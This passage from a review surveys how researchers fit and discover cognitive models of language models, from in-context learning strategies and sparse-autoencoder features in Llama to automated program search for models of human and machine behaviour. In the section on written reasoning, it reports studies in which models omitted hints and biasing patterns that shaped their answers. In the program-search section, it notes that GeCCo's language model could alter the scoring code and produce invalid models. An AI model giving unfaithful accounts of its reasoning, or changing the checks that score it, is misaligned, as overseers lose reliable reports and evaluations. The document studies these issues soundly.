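The fitted parameters predicted held-out choices with a mean squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for random parameter values. This is an easy test to pass because it compares different settings of the same model. A model with no imagined listener, such as a table of how positive each phrase sounds, might predict the choices equally well. The fitted weights usefully summarise how a language model behaves in these stories, but they are weak evidence that it reasons about what a listener will infer.

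### Memorising or generalising

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied which strategy a network uses to learn this way, and why. They trained networks of the type used for language models on three artificial tasks, one of which was to predict the next ball drawn from an urn from the previous draws.

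In a simplified version, training uses only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%. The network then sees 50 red and 50 white balls. Two strategies give very different predictions:

- A memorising predictor works out which training urn the balls probably came from. The sequence is far more likely with the 20% urn, so it gives red a probability of about 20%.
- A generalising predictor allows for any mixture. It counts the balls and adds one to each colour, so it gives red a probability of 51/102, or 50%.

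Networks trained on few urns behaved like the memorising predictor, and networks trained on many behaved like the generalising one. With numbers in between, they generalised at first but memorised after longer training. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this with a weighted average of the memorising prediction M and the generalising prediction G:

prediction = w × M + (1 − w) × G, where w = 1/(1 + exp(−η))

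η = c × N^(1−a) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^b − K_G^b)

N is the amount of training. L_G and L_M are the two predictors' average errors on the training data, and K_G and K_M are their complexities, estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. The fitted parameters are a, b and c. The memorising predictor makes smaller errors on the training urns, but it needs a list of them.

Suppose the complexity term is 6, a is 0.5, and the error term is 3 after 10,000 training steps. Then η is −3 and the weight of memorising is 5%. The error term grows with the square root of the number of training steps, so it reaches 6 after 40,000 steps and 9 after 90,000. The weight of memorising rises to 50% and then 95%.

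More urns make the list longer, and the model predicts that the time until memorising takes over grows faster than the number of urns. The experiments broadly confirmed this, although the last two measurements deviated from the prediction. The fit was also very good overall. In the urn task, for example, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs averaged 0.97. Only three parameters were fitted across 11 training runs, so the weights could not be chosen separately to suit each case.

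The comparison covered only two strategies and sequences like those in training. It also used no information from inside the networks, so a network could match the memorising predictor's behaviour without storing a list of urns or calculating how likely each one is.

### Looking for the model's variables in Llama

When a language model's weights are public, researchers can fit a cognitive model to its behaviour and then look for the cognitive model's variables inside the network. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues did this with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024).

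Llama had to choose left or right twice. The first choice led to one of two places but never brought a reward, and the second choice did. To learn which way to go first, Llama had to take that later reward into account. It often found the best route, while the version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance.

Demircan and colleagues compared three models of Llama's choices. Q-learning, which applies temporal-difference learning to actions, fitted best, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better). A version that ignored future rewards scored 2,864, and a model that only repeated earlier choices scored 5,745, which is worse than chance.

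They then trained sparse autoencoders on Llama's activations and looked for features that rose and fell with the Q-learning model's prediction error. The best match, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58. Like dopamine firing, it jumped when a reward or a move was unexpected. They tested it with two interventions:

1. They set the feature to zero before each choice. Llama earned less, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting the feature least related to the error to zero did not make its choices less like Q-learning.
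2. They held the feature at −10. In later layers, the features' correlations with the model's values and errors fell substantially.

The results were similar in another task, in which Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning programs on a five-by-five grid. Removing four error-like features made its predictions significantly worse, while removing four unrelated features had little effect.

In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama saw a long walk through a network of named places and predicted the next name. Temporal-difference learning can also learn which places tend to follow one another, and the errors from this form of it had a correlation of up to 0.60 with Llama's features. A measure of surprise based on counting transitions reached only 0.18. Removing the best-matching feature reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

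These interventions show that Llama uses the features, which a behavioural fit can't show. But they don't show that Llama computes r + γV(next) − V(now). A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the feature's variation, and many other signals also rise when something surprising happens. A stronger test would set the feature to a chosen error and check whether the value of the last action changes by the amount the algorithm predicts. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which circuits produce the signals and that the work should be repeated on other language models.

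*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a proof that a network of this general type can run the algorithm. With suitable weights, each layer can carry out one round of temporal-difference updates on the examples in the prompt. This makes the hypothesis about Llama more plausible, but the proof uses weights chosen to make the network run the algorithm.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) used activation patching on a task similar to the walk through named places, copying activations between prompts based on different graphs, such as a grid and a ring. Copying activations in late layers made the model favour neighbours from the source prompt's graph, even for connections that had never appeared in the receiving prompt. The activations therefore carried information about the graph itself, not just a record of recent moves. The test doesn't establish how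 the model learned the graph.

### Problems with language models as participants

Small changes in wording can change a language model's answers, so a fitted parameter may describe the prompt as much as the model. Murthy and colleagues varied their prompts by shuffling the order of the phrases and telling each story in the first, second and third person. The interface can matter too, as McCoy and colleagues noticed informally when GPT-4 reversed lists much better in its chat interface than through the programming interface they used for their experiments. Running the same prompt a hundred times is more like asking one person a hundred times, if that person forgot each earlier attempt, than like testing a hundred participants.

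Many psychological tests are also in the training data. Keller and Eisenmann discuss tests of whether someone can track another person's beliefs. In one, a person finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that actually contains popcorn, and the participant has to say what the person believes is inside. GPT-3.5 passed the standard version but often failed when the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn. This suggests memorisation, but a later study found that many such errors disappeared when the prompt explained what a transparent bag allows someone to see. The models may therefore have had trouble working out what the person could see, rather than inferring what the person believed.

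Most cognitive models cover a single task. The model of polite speech needs a fixed list of phrases. When Murthy and colleagues tried to extend it to open-ended replies, smaller language models couldn't produce alternatives that covered the full range of opinions. A model fitted to choices about cakes may also be of little use for understanding how the same system reviews computer code.

The parameters may not mean the same thing for language models as they do for people. Yoon and colleagues included a small penalty for longer phrases because they take people more effort to say. Murthy and colleagues dropped this penalty because the language models only picked an option from a list. Other assumptions about people are harder to spot. A high ω_soc in a person suggests concern for someone's feelings, but in a language model it could come from training data in which reviews and conversations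 are often polite. Murthy and colleagues accept that the goals in their cognitive model may not be the ones that best describe language models.

Finally, results can change with each release. Accuracy figures for GPT-4 from 2023 are weak evidence about current systems, although the effect of probability persisted at least until o1. Results may also differ between companies' models. An Anthropic researcher reported in 2026 that some Claude models could sometimes detect a concept he had inserted into their activations. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure to reproduce this in Llama, and tentatively attributes the ability to Anthropic's training. A cognitive model of language models in general therefore needs evidence from several model families and more than one generation.

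### Written reasoning as a record of the process

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks like the record psychologists get when they ask people to think aloud. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that such records can be good evidence if people report only what they are already attending to, and do so while they work or immediately afterwards. Asking people to explain or justify their thoughts can change how they think. They may also be unable to report steps that have become automatic.

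Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977 how badly people can explain their own choices. In one of their studies, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had influenced them.

Language models have also failed to report what influenced their answers. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but in their written reasoning they gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions for models trained to reason. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned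 it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Ericsson and Simon's conditions imply that an explanation given after the answer, such as Claude's account of its addition, should be weaker evidence than reasoning written before it. But reasoning written beforehand differs from thinking aloud, because the model computes each new token partly from what it has already written. The text is therefore part of the process as well as a report on it, and writing it can change the outcome. Ku and colleagues describe tasks, including recognising faces and learning categories that have exceptions, on which both people and models do worse when they reason in words.

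Researchers can also experiment on the written reasoning, because it is part of the process that produces the answer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that generates five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then five probability estimates from each piece. If estimates based on the same reasoning agree but differ from those based on other reasoning, the text had a large influence on the answer. Even then, the text could omit a hint that shaped the reasoning.

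Apparent changes of mind should be interpreted with similar caution. A model may write something like "wait" and switch to another approach, as if it had had an insight. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counted only switches that came with such a cue and a real change of plan, and found them in about 5% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to a set of mathematics problems. Across the models and tasks in the study, answers after a switch were usually less accurate than answers without one. Models may switch more often on hard problems, so this doesn't prove that switching makes answers less accurate, but it gives little support to interpreting the switches as insights.

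Written reasoning may also become less available as evidence, because the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without it. A model that writes little or no reasoning may still have taken many steps, just as mental processing can continue while a person silently performs a practised skill.

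## Letting machines write the cognitive models

Murthy and colleagues borrowed their model of polite speech from psychologists, and Demircan and colleagues took Q-learning from computer science. Most tasks have no existing model to borrow, so some researchers now have machines search for one. The model can be a tiny neural network, an equation or a computer program. Researchers developed these methods mainly to study people and animals, and have only recently applied them to language models.

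### Networks with one to four units

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries its units' activations from each step to the next. It can replace the reward-learning model in a bandit task. That model carries two numbers, Q_A and Q_B, from trial to trial and updates them by a rule that psychologists wrote. The recurrent network carries its activations instead, and gradient descent finds the update rule.

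Most such networks have too many units for anyone to work out what the rule is. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used very small ones. Their method works like this:

1. Take the choices and rewards of one animal or person.
2. Train networks of different sizes to predict each choice from what came before.
3. Score each network on choices left out of training, and find the smallest one that does about as well as the larger ones.
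4. Compare it with hand-built models that carry the same number of values between trials.

They used eight datasets from six tasks. Monkeys and mice did a reversal task, in which one of two options is rewarded more often until the two swap without warning. Rats and mice did a two-stage task, in which each option usually leads to one of two places but sometimes to the other, and one place gives a reward more often. In a third task, for mice, the options also sometimes swap the places they usually lead to. The three human tasks each had between 918 and 1,961 participants.

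On every animal dataset, the networks predicted choices better than all of the more than 30 hand-built models. Two units were enough for the reversal task in monkeys and the two-stage task in rats, while the third task needed four. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 weights, while a hand-built model has 2 to 10 parameters, so only their scores on choices left out of training are very informative. Ji-An and colleagues also trained networks on choices simulated with known algorithms. The networks predicted new choices as well as the true algorithm did, and the best network tracked the same number of values as the true algorithm.

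The memory of a network with a single unit is one number, so a graph can show its whole update rule. We can express this number as a preference L, the logarithm of P(A)/P(B), which is 0 when both options are equally likely. For each outcome, the graph plots the change in L against its previous value. For example, L might always move a quarter of the way towards a target, which is 2 after a win on A, −2 after a win on B and 0 after any loss.

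| L before the trial | Change after a win on A | Change after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 |

The points for each outcome lie on a straight line because the learning rate is constant. After a win on A, the change reaches zero at L = 2, so repeated wins bring the preference to 2 and no further. Someone who used Bayes' rule would produce a different graph. If one option is always good and the other bad, a loss on A is as much evidence for B as a win on B, so the two outcomes would have the same effect on the preference.

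The network for one monkey looked more like the table than like Bayes' rule, since losses moved the preference towards zero. But its lines were curved, which means the monkey's learning rate depended on its current preference, a property none of the hand-built models had. Another network suggested that when a choice went unrewarded, its value drifted towards the value of the other option rather than towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to an ordinary reward-learning model, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the two-unit network.

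In the two-stage task, some rats and mice became indifferent between the options when a reward followed an unusual transition. Animals that showed this indifference more strongly tended to do better at the task (correlation of 0.62).

The networks need a lot of data. They overtook hand-built models only with 500 to 3,000 trials per individual, but the people in these studies did 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices and then trained a small network to imitate its predictions for one individual. For one mouse, this cut the trials needed from 3,000 to 350. The best networks for people still had 5 to 20 units, too many to show in a simple graph, so the researchers had to summarise the networks' rules with regressions.

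Ji-An and colleagues also studied an artificial network they had trained to earn rewards in a two-stage task. The graph of its preferences looked more like Bayesian inference than like planning with a model of the task, which earlier researchers had concluded such networks do. It deviated slightly from Bayesian inference in ways that depended on the order of earlier events. Such a graph shows how the network's preferences change, but not which of its units cause the change.

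### Equations from a trained network

With a graph, a person still has to put the rule into words or symbols. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* introduces SPICE, which automates this step too. SPICE trains a recurrent network on people's choices, records how the network's internal values change from trial to trial, and searches for a short equation that produces the same changes. The search method is sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy, according to the SPICE documentation (2024).

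*An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) explains that SINDy starts with a library of possible terms and looks for a combination that uses only a few of them. Suppose the library contains r, Q and Q², and the value of a machine goes from 0.5 to 0.6 after a win and then to 0.48 after a loss. These two equations both fit:

change in Q = 0.2r − 0.2Q
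change in Q = 0.183r − 0.333Q²

The top equation is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.2. If another loss follows, this rule predicts a change of −0.096, while the other equation predicts −0.077. More trials, if varied enough, would therefore rule out one of them.

SINDy needs a record of the quantity it is modelling, but nobody can observe a person's Q, so SPICE uses the network's internal values instead. If the network has learned the wrong values, the equation SPICE finds will be wrong too, even if it is simple.

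In simulations, SPICE recovered the equations and parameters of known reward-learning models. For people playing a two-armed bandit, it found new equations that predicted choices better than existing models did. The equations for participants with depression lacked a nonlinear part that made other participants' exploration more flexible. SPICE thus let people differ in the form of their equation, whereas most fitted models let them differ only in its parameters. *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues, 2025) also found nonlinear learning, using a broadly similar method.

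The library limits what the search can find. A sum of powers and products can describe a value that rises and falls, but not a procedure that checks a list item by item.

### Programs written by language models

Programs can contain lists, loops and conditions, so they can express far more algorithms. But there are too many possible programs to try them all, and a small random change usually breaks a program. Language models make the search practical because they write working code and their training data include the psychology literature.

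Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted a tool called FunSearch, which had been built for mathematics. It imitates evolution:

1. Start with a simple program that predicts the next choice from earlier choices and rewards.
2. Show a language model some of the programs written so far, and have it write a new version.
3. Fit the new program's parameters to each individual's choices and score its predictions.
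4. Return the better programs to the pool and repeat.

The resulting programs predicted the choices of people, rats and fruit flies better than the best existing models. GeCCo, another system from 2025, relies less on evolution. Its language model writes cognitive models as Python functions and revises them after feedback on how well they predict (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026, *Toward an automated science of the mind*).

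A search that rewards only good scores can reward invalid programs. For example, a program that gives each of two options a probability of 0.9 will score well whatever the person chooses, even though the probabilities add up to more than 1. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, found such errors in some of GeCCo's final models, which arose because GeCCo lets the language model change the scoring code. Their system, DisCo, keeps that code fixed and adds two checks.

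The Validator rejects programs that break the logic of the task. A program must give the same prediction each time it runs on the same data, and it must not use the choice it is predicting or anything that happened later. To test this, the Validator scrambles later trials and checks that the prediction stays the same.

The Cleaner looks for redundant parameters. If two parameters rise and fall together across people, as α and β can in the bandit model, neither is very informative on its own. A parameter that hardly varies captures little about how people differ. The Cleaner has the language model merge or remove such parameters, and keeps the simpler program if it scores about as well.

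Kwon and colleagues tested DisCo on planning, learning and memory tasks, with 386 to 1,358 people in each. They started the search both from an established model and from a minimal one with no psychological content. The table shows average BIC scores (lower is better) for people left out of the search.

| Task | Hand-built model | DisCo, starting from that model | DisCo, starting from the minimal model |
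|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 221.3 | 240.5 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 74.5 | 70.6 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

DisCo did better than the hand-built model on every task. Starting the search from the established model improved the results for planning but worsened them for learning and memory, so knowledge from the literature can also hinder a search.

In the learning task, the hand-built model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad outcomes. DisCo's model has a single learning rate and explains the differences by how quickly people forget options they haven't chosen. It predicts that people will be slower to return to an option the longer they have ignored it, which a new experiment could test.

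When Kwon and colleagues removed both checks and started the planning search from a simpler model, the average score improved from 221 to 158. But 17.8% of the accepted programs gave different predictions when run again, and 2.5% used the choice they were supposed to predict, so some of the apparent improvement probably came from these invalid programs.

In a direct comparison, all 15 of DisCo's final models passed the validity checks, compared with 9 of GeCCo's 15. Among the valid models, DisCo's also scored better on average, although the scoring procedure matched the one DisCo uses in its search.

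### Readable programs that people don't understand

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) calls models written as code inherently interpretable. A later study by some of Castro's group, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), gives reason to doubt this. Using five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies, the researchers searched first for programs that predicted as well as possible, and then for simpler programs that kept at least 50%, 75% or 90% of the improvement over a hand-built model.

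The best-fitting programs predicted about as well as large recurrent networks overall. They had comments and familiar variable names, but were so long and repetitive that they were hard to interpret. By a standard estimate for code, they took almost 13 times as much effort to understand as the hand-built models. Kasenberg and colleagues could easily understand the simplest programs, and the middle group with moderate effort, but they often couldn't fully understand the programs that kept 90% of the improvement.

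Readers can misinterpret even a short program. In one task, people chose among four keys that gave between 1 and 100 points. At first, the programs seemed to adjust the chosen key's value a little after each reward, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule does. When the researchers removed parts of the programs to see what mattered, they found that a simpler rule was enough. The latest reward could replace the chosen key's old value, while the values of the other keys moved gradually towards the average of recent rewards.

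This rule makes an odd prediction about someone who presses the same key twice and gets 80 points, then 50. The key's value is now 50, regardless of the earlier 80, but the 80 also raised the values of the other keys. The person should therefore be more likely to switch than if the first reward had been 20. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the opposite. Kasenberg and colleagues looked at the data and found the pattern the new rule predicts. The program was useful once they had analyzed it and worked out what it implied, which takes more than being able to read it.

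### Rock-paper-scissors against bots

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of search to compare people with language models. The data came from 411 people and four language models playing rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots, in games of 300 rounds. Each bot played in a pattern that a player could learn to exploit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the simpler type of bot, mainly because they found the patterns sooner.

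The discovered programs predicted held-out games better than a hand-built model from behavioural game theory. They predicted people and GPT-OSS-120B about as well as a recurrent network did, and the other three models better than the network did. Many programs for the same player scored almost equally well, so Wang and colleagues chose the simplest one within 0.005 of the best score.

All the chosen programs learn the value of moves and predict the opponent's next move. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The Gemini programs keep a table of how often one move follows another, and the GPT 5.1 program keeps a larger table. Against a bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, a simple count ends up near one third for each move, which doesn't help predict the next one, while a table of what follows what soon does. The program for people can still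 learn to beat such a bot, because the values it gives its own moves depend on the previous round.

Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses. They studied only the moves and left the question of whether the language models contain anything like these tables to future work.

### Wrong answers to visual puzzles

The largest study of this kind covers a much less restricted task. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) modelled errors on ARC, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

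In one puzzle, the least common shape turns red and all the others turn blue. A program for it could be:

1. Find all the shapes.
2. Pick the least common one.
3. Colour it red and the others blue.

In the most frequent wrong answer, the rightmost shape was coloured red. Changing step 2 to "pick the rightmost one" reproduces this error. The faulty rule works on the first two examples in the puzzle but not the third.

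Brown and colleagues explained a student's sums in the same way, by finding a small fault in a correct procedure. They had to work out the possible faults themselves, whereas LeGris and colleagues have a language model propose them:

1. Take a correct program for the puzzle, written in a special language with 160 operations on grids. People had written 400 of these programs, and a language model wrote 361 more.
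2. Show a language model the puzzle, the program and one wrong answer. Have it suggest changes to a few lines that would lead to this answer, with 15 attempts in all.
3. Run every changed program and keep those that reproduce the wrong answer, allowing for up to two wrong cells in all but the smallest grids.

The human data consisted of 7,402 wrong answers from 1,387 people on 723 puzzles, after the researchers removed likely slips and blank or copied grids. The machines were Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, two language models that reason in writing before they answer. The researchers ran GPT-OSS at three levels of reasoning effort and collected ten answers per puzzle at each level. The table covers the 400 puzzles that both people and machines attempted.

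| | Correct answers | Wrong answers reproduced | Extra shortening of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.5% | 13.9 points |
| Qwen | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9 points |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6 points |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3 points |

The last column shows how much shorter the faulty programs were than programs made the same way for correct answers. This comparison is needed because the method can shorten a program but never lengthen it. The machines' figures come from only 56 puzzles, so they aren't directly comparable with the figure for people. Still, GPT-OSS's faulty rules became simpler as its reasoning effort fell.

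The share of wrong answers reproduced measures fit rather than prediction, because the language model sees each wrong answer before it writes the program. A program for one puzzle can't be used to predict answers to another, so there are no held-out answers to test it on. LeGris and colleagues also had no hand-built models to compare with, since writing thousands of them would have been impractical. They instead compared their method with a search through all 16.7 million programs that differ from a correct one by a single edit. That search reproduced 25.8% of people's wrong answers, about half as many as their method did.

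They also tested the method on 148 artificial errors generated by known programs. With up to three edits, it found a program that reproduced the error in all but one case. It found the original program only about two-thirds of the time, and otherwise found a different one with the same output. For people's real errors, it found a median of two programs per answer.

People and machines both often based a colour or position on the wrong feature, as in the rightmost-shape error, and both adopted rules that fitted only some of the examples. When people's rules fitted only some examples, they fitted the first ones shown more often than the last. This may be because people check a rule against the first examples and then stop, or because puzzle designers put simpler examples first. Among the machines, only GPT-OSS at high effort showed a similar pattern.

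The differences were smaller but measurable. Between 10% and 16% of the machines' faulty programs contained added arithmetic, compared with about 5% of people's. People more often left out a single drawing or colouring step. A classifier given only the changes to a program could tell human errors from machine errors better than chance, but not reliably when the machine was more accurate than people. People and machines also had trouble with different puzzles. Their success rates across puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between machines.

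LeGris and colleagues tested only the machines' answers. The weights of both language models are public, but the researchers didn't look for the programs' variables in the models' activations or compare the programs with the models' written reasoning. The programs describe rules that a solver may have applied but, according to the researchers, not how the solver arrived at those rules. Some categories of error may also reflect the tendencies of Gemini, the family of language models that both wrote the programs and sorted them.

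### From candidates to internal steps

These methods largely remove the shortage of candidate algorithms for simple choice tasks, but they help less where nobody can say what a correct answer is. LeGris and colleagues could study ARC because every puzzle has a correct program to start from, but there is no such program for continuing a story.

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people answer open-ended questions by building a small mental model for each new situation and reasoning within it. The paper models this building step as writing a program. In its system, a language model turns a story about a sports event into a short program with probabilities, and a standard procedure calculates the answers. The system matched people's judgements better than a language model alone did, but how the language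 model determines what goes into each program remains unexplained.

Automation also doesn't remove the influence of existing theories. Jagadish and colleagues warn that language models bring biases from their training data to the search. Some of Kasenberg and colleagues' prompts even told the language model to add ideas common in the literature. Their search still found new rules, but it could miss an algorithm unlike any in the literature.

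Jagadish and colleagues also want to automate the rest of the research process. In their plan, one system proposes experiments, a network trained on human behaviour simulates the participants, another system writes and compares models, and a critic scores how interesting the results are. Researchers then test the best ideas on real people. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) describes a working version of one part, in which language models revise a cognitive model until it predicts as well as Centaur, a large network trained on human choices. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that simulated participants may behave plausibly for the wrong reasons, and that the critic could end up rewarding mere novelty.

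They also acknowledge that a search can produce different programs that predict exactly the same behaviour. Generating more programs will not solve this, so they suggest requiring each one to predict brain recordings too. Sun and colleagues used evidence from inside a language model earlier in the process, to generate ideas. They recorded which groups of features were active while the model simulated people in a two-stage task, and had a second model use these records to propose changes to a cognitive model of the people.

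For language models with public weights, researchers could also test the programs by intervening on the models' activations. The program that models how GPT-OSS plays rock-paper-scissors counts the opponent's moves. Researchers could search GPT-OSS's activations for this count, copy it from one game into another, and check whether GPT-OSS's next move changes as the program predicts.

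## Whether an algorithm explains behaviour

Researchers could describe a network's algorithm correctly and still disagree about whether the description explains what the network does. The disagreement is clearest when a network usually follows a rule but sometimes breaks it.

Imagine a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 99. It always gets the last two digits of the answer right. A final unit then decides whether to write a 1 in front of them, using this total:

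t = a + b + 0.3c − 9.5

Here a and b are the tens digits of the two numbers, and c is 1 if the units column produces a carry and 0 if it doesn't. The network writes the 1 if t is above zero.

| Sum | a + b | c | t | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 45 | 8 | 1 | −1.2 | 92 | 92 |
| 52 + 50 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 102 | 102 |
| 67 + 45 | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 + 45 | 9 | 1 | −0.2 | 2 | 102 |

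The network fails when the tens digits add up to 9 and there is a carry, because the carry's weight is too small to push t above zero. This makes 450 of its 10,000 answers 100 too low. With a carry weight of 0.6, the network would get every answer right. Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez found a similar weakness in a small trained network in 2023.

If we describe this network as adding correctly, we predict 95.5% of its 10,000 answers. A rule that ignores the carry when determining whether to write the 1 predicts all of them, including the wrong ones.

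### Explaining a capacity by simpler capacities

The philosopher Robert Cummins described functional analysis in *The Nature of Psychological Explanation* (1983). It explains a capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones and showing how exercising them in the right order amounts to exercising the original. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, retells one of Cummins's examples. After looking at a bright light, people see an afterimage on the wall, and it seems to shrink as they walk towards the wall. Cummins explains this by the capacities to register the size of the image on the retina, to judge the distance to the wall, and to work out an object's size from the two. The image on the retina stays the same size while the distance decreases, so the afterimage looks smaller. The explanation doesn't depend on which parts of the brain carry out these steps.

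For the adding network, the simpler capacities are adding two digits, registering a carry, including it in the tens digit, and writing a 1 in front when needed. The no-carry rule shows which of these is defective. A child who had learned the same faulty procedure would make the same 450 mistakes, and the same explanation would apply.

The best argument for functional analysis is that the same explanation can apply to many different systems. Bechtel and Shagrir give an example from biology in which two components suppress each other. Under a wide range of conditions, this arrangement works as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on but stays on until the signal becomes much weaker. Biologists often find it in networks of genes. The arrangement explains why so many different cells have such switches, whereas a list of the molecules in one cell would explain only that cell.

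Marr's computational level adds the reason a system performs a particular operation. Bechtel and Shagrir describe a group of brain cells that receives signals about how fast the eyes are moving and produces signals about where they should point. The cells add up velocity over time because that is how velocity and position are related in the eyes. Similarly, the adding network should write a 1 for 57 + 45 because the total is over 99. This explains why the network's answer is wrong, but not what causes the network to give it.

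We could break a capacity down into simpler ones in many ways and call each breakdown an explanation, so Cummins requires independent evidence that the system has the simpler capacities. If we explain a child's long division by the capacities to copy, multiply and add, we have to check separately that the child can do these things. In the adding network, we could check whether the carry always appears in the tens digit.

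Functional analysis explains less when the exceptions have no pattern. If the 450 wrong answers were scattered at random, no missing capacity would account for them. We could only say that the network has the capacity to add and that something occasionally interferes with it, as when a tired person makes a slip.

### Whether the parts have to be real

Mechanist philosophers think this kind of explanation is incomplete. In their view, we explain a phenomenon by describing the parts that produce it, what each part does and how the parts are organised. Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly correspond to elements of the mechanism behind it. Otherwise, it only redescribes the phenomenon. Piccinini and Craver (2011) conclude in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*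 that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism, which becomes a full explanation once someone fills in the missing structure.

The adding network shows why the parts might matter. The no-carry rule predicts every answer, but so does an account in which the network correctly computes 57 + 45 as 102 and a later part deletes the 1. The second account gives a different cause for the mistake. If it is right, some activation in the network should indicate that the answer is over 99, and switching off the later part should fix the mistake. Researchers have to examine the units to find out which account is right.

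Craver also distinguishes how-possibly models, which describe something that could produce the behaviour, from how-actually models, which describe what does produce it. Both accounts of the adding network start out as how-possibly models. Weiskopf accepts this distinction but thinks it is about evidence. We can gather evidence for or against an account of someone's capacities just as we can for an account of their neurons, so a functional analysis need not remain a how-possibly model.

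He also argues that good cognitive models contain elements that match no particular part of the brain. For example, some models of how people sort objects into categories contain an "attentional gate" that gives colour more weight than shape, or the reverse. Attention affects people's judgements in this way, but there may be no single place in the brain where it happens. Other models represent several features of the brain as a single element. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter attribute differences in how well people understand sentences to a limited supply of one mental resource, which corresponds to a combination of chemical signalling, energy supply and wiring in the brain.

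Weiskopf's most extreme example comes from John Hummel and Irving Biederman's model of how people recognise objects. The model breaks an object into simple shapes such as blocks and cones, and units that represent the same shape have to fire at the same time. Special links, which carry signals at infinite speed, keep these units synchronised. Hummel and Biederman say the infinite speed is clearly incorrect, but the model needs the links to work. A mechanist could reply that the model explains how people recognise objects if their neurons are synchronised, but not how the neurons become synchronised. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine the rest of the model's explanation.

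The dispute narrows when we ask what counts as a real part. Craver's criteria, as Weiskopf reports them, are that a part has a stable set of properties, that we can detect it in several independent ways, that we can intervene on it, and that it exists under normal conditions. Weiskopf points out that an attentional gate meets all four. For example, experimenters can detect its effects in categorisation and similarity judgements, and can change it by rewarding people for attending to colour. The philosopher Stuart Glennan allows that a part may be spread out, so he counts such models as mechanistic. Weiskopf replies that the word "mechanism" means little if spread-out processes count as parts.

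This disagreement matters less in a neural network than it might in a brain. If the carry were spread over 500 units that also had other functions, no single unit would be the carry counter. Researchers could still look for the carry as a direction in activation space, which counts as a match for a variable in causal abstraction. A mechanist who accepts such a direction as a real part can agree with Weiskopf about most cognitive models of networks, while one who requires a separate physical location would reject many of them. The infinitely fast links would fail both standards, because there is nothing in the brain to intervene on.

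*Psychology and Neuroscience* (2022) also criticises the mechanists' argument. It objects that Piccinini and Craver claim that functional analyses are sketches, but support this with claims about what good explanations should be like. Even if a mechanist convinced us that psychologists ought to identify parts, that would not show that psychologists' current explanations are unfinished versions of something else.

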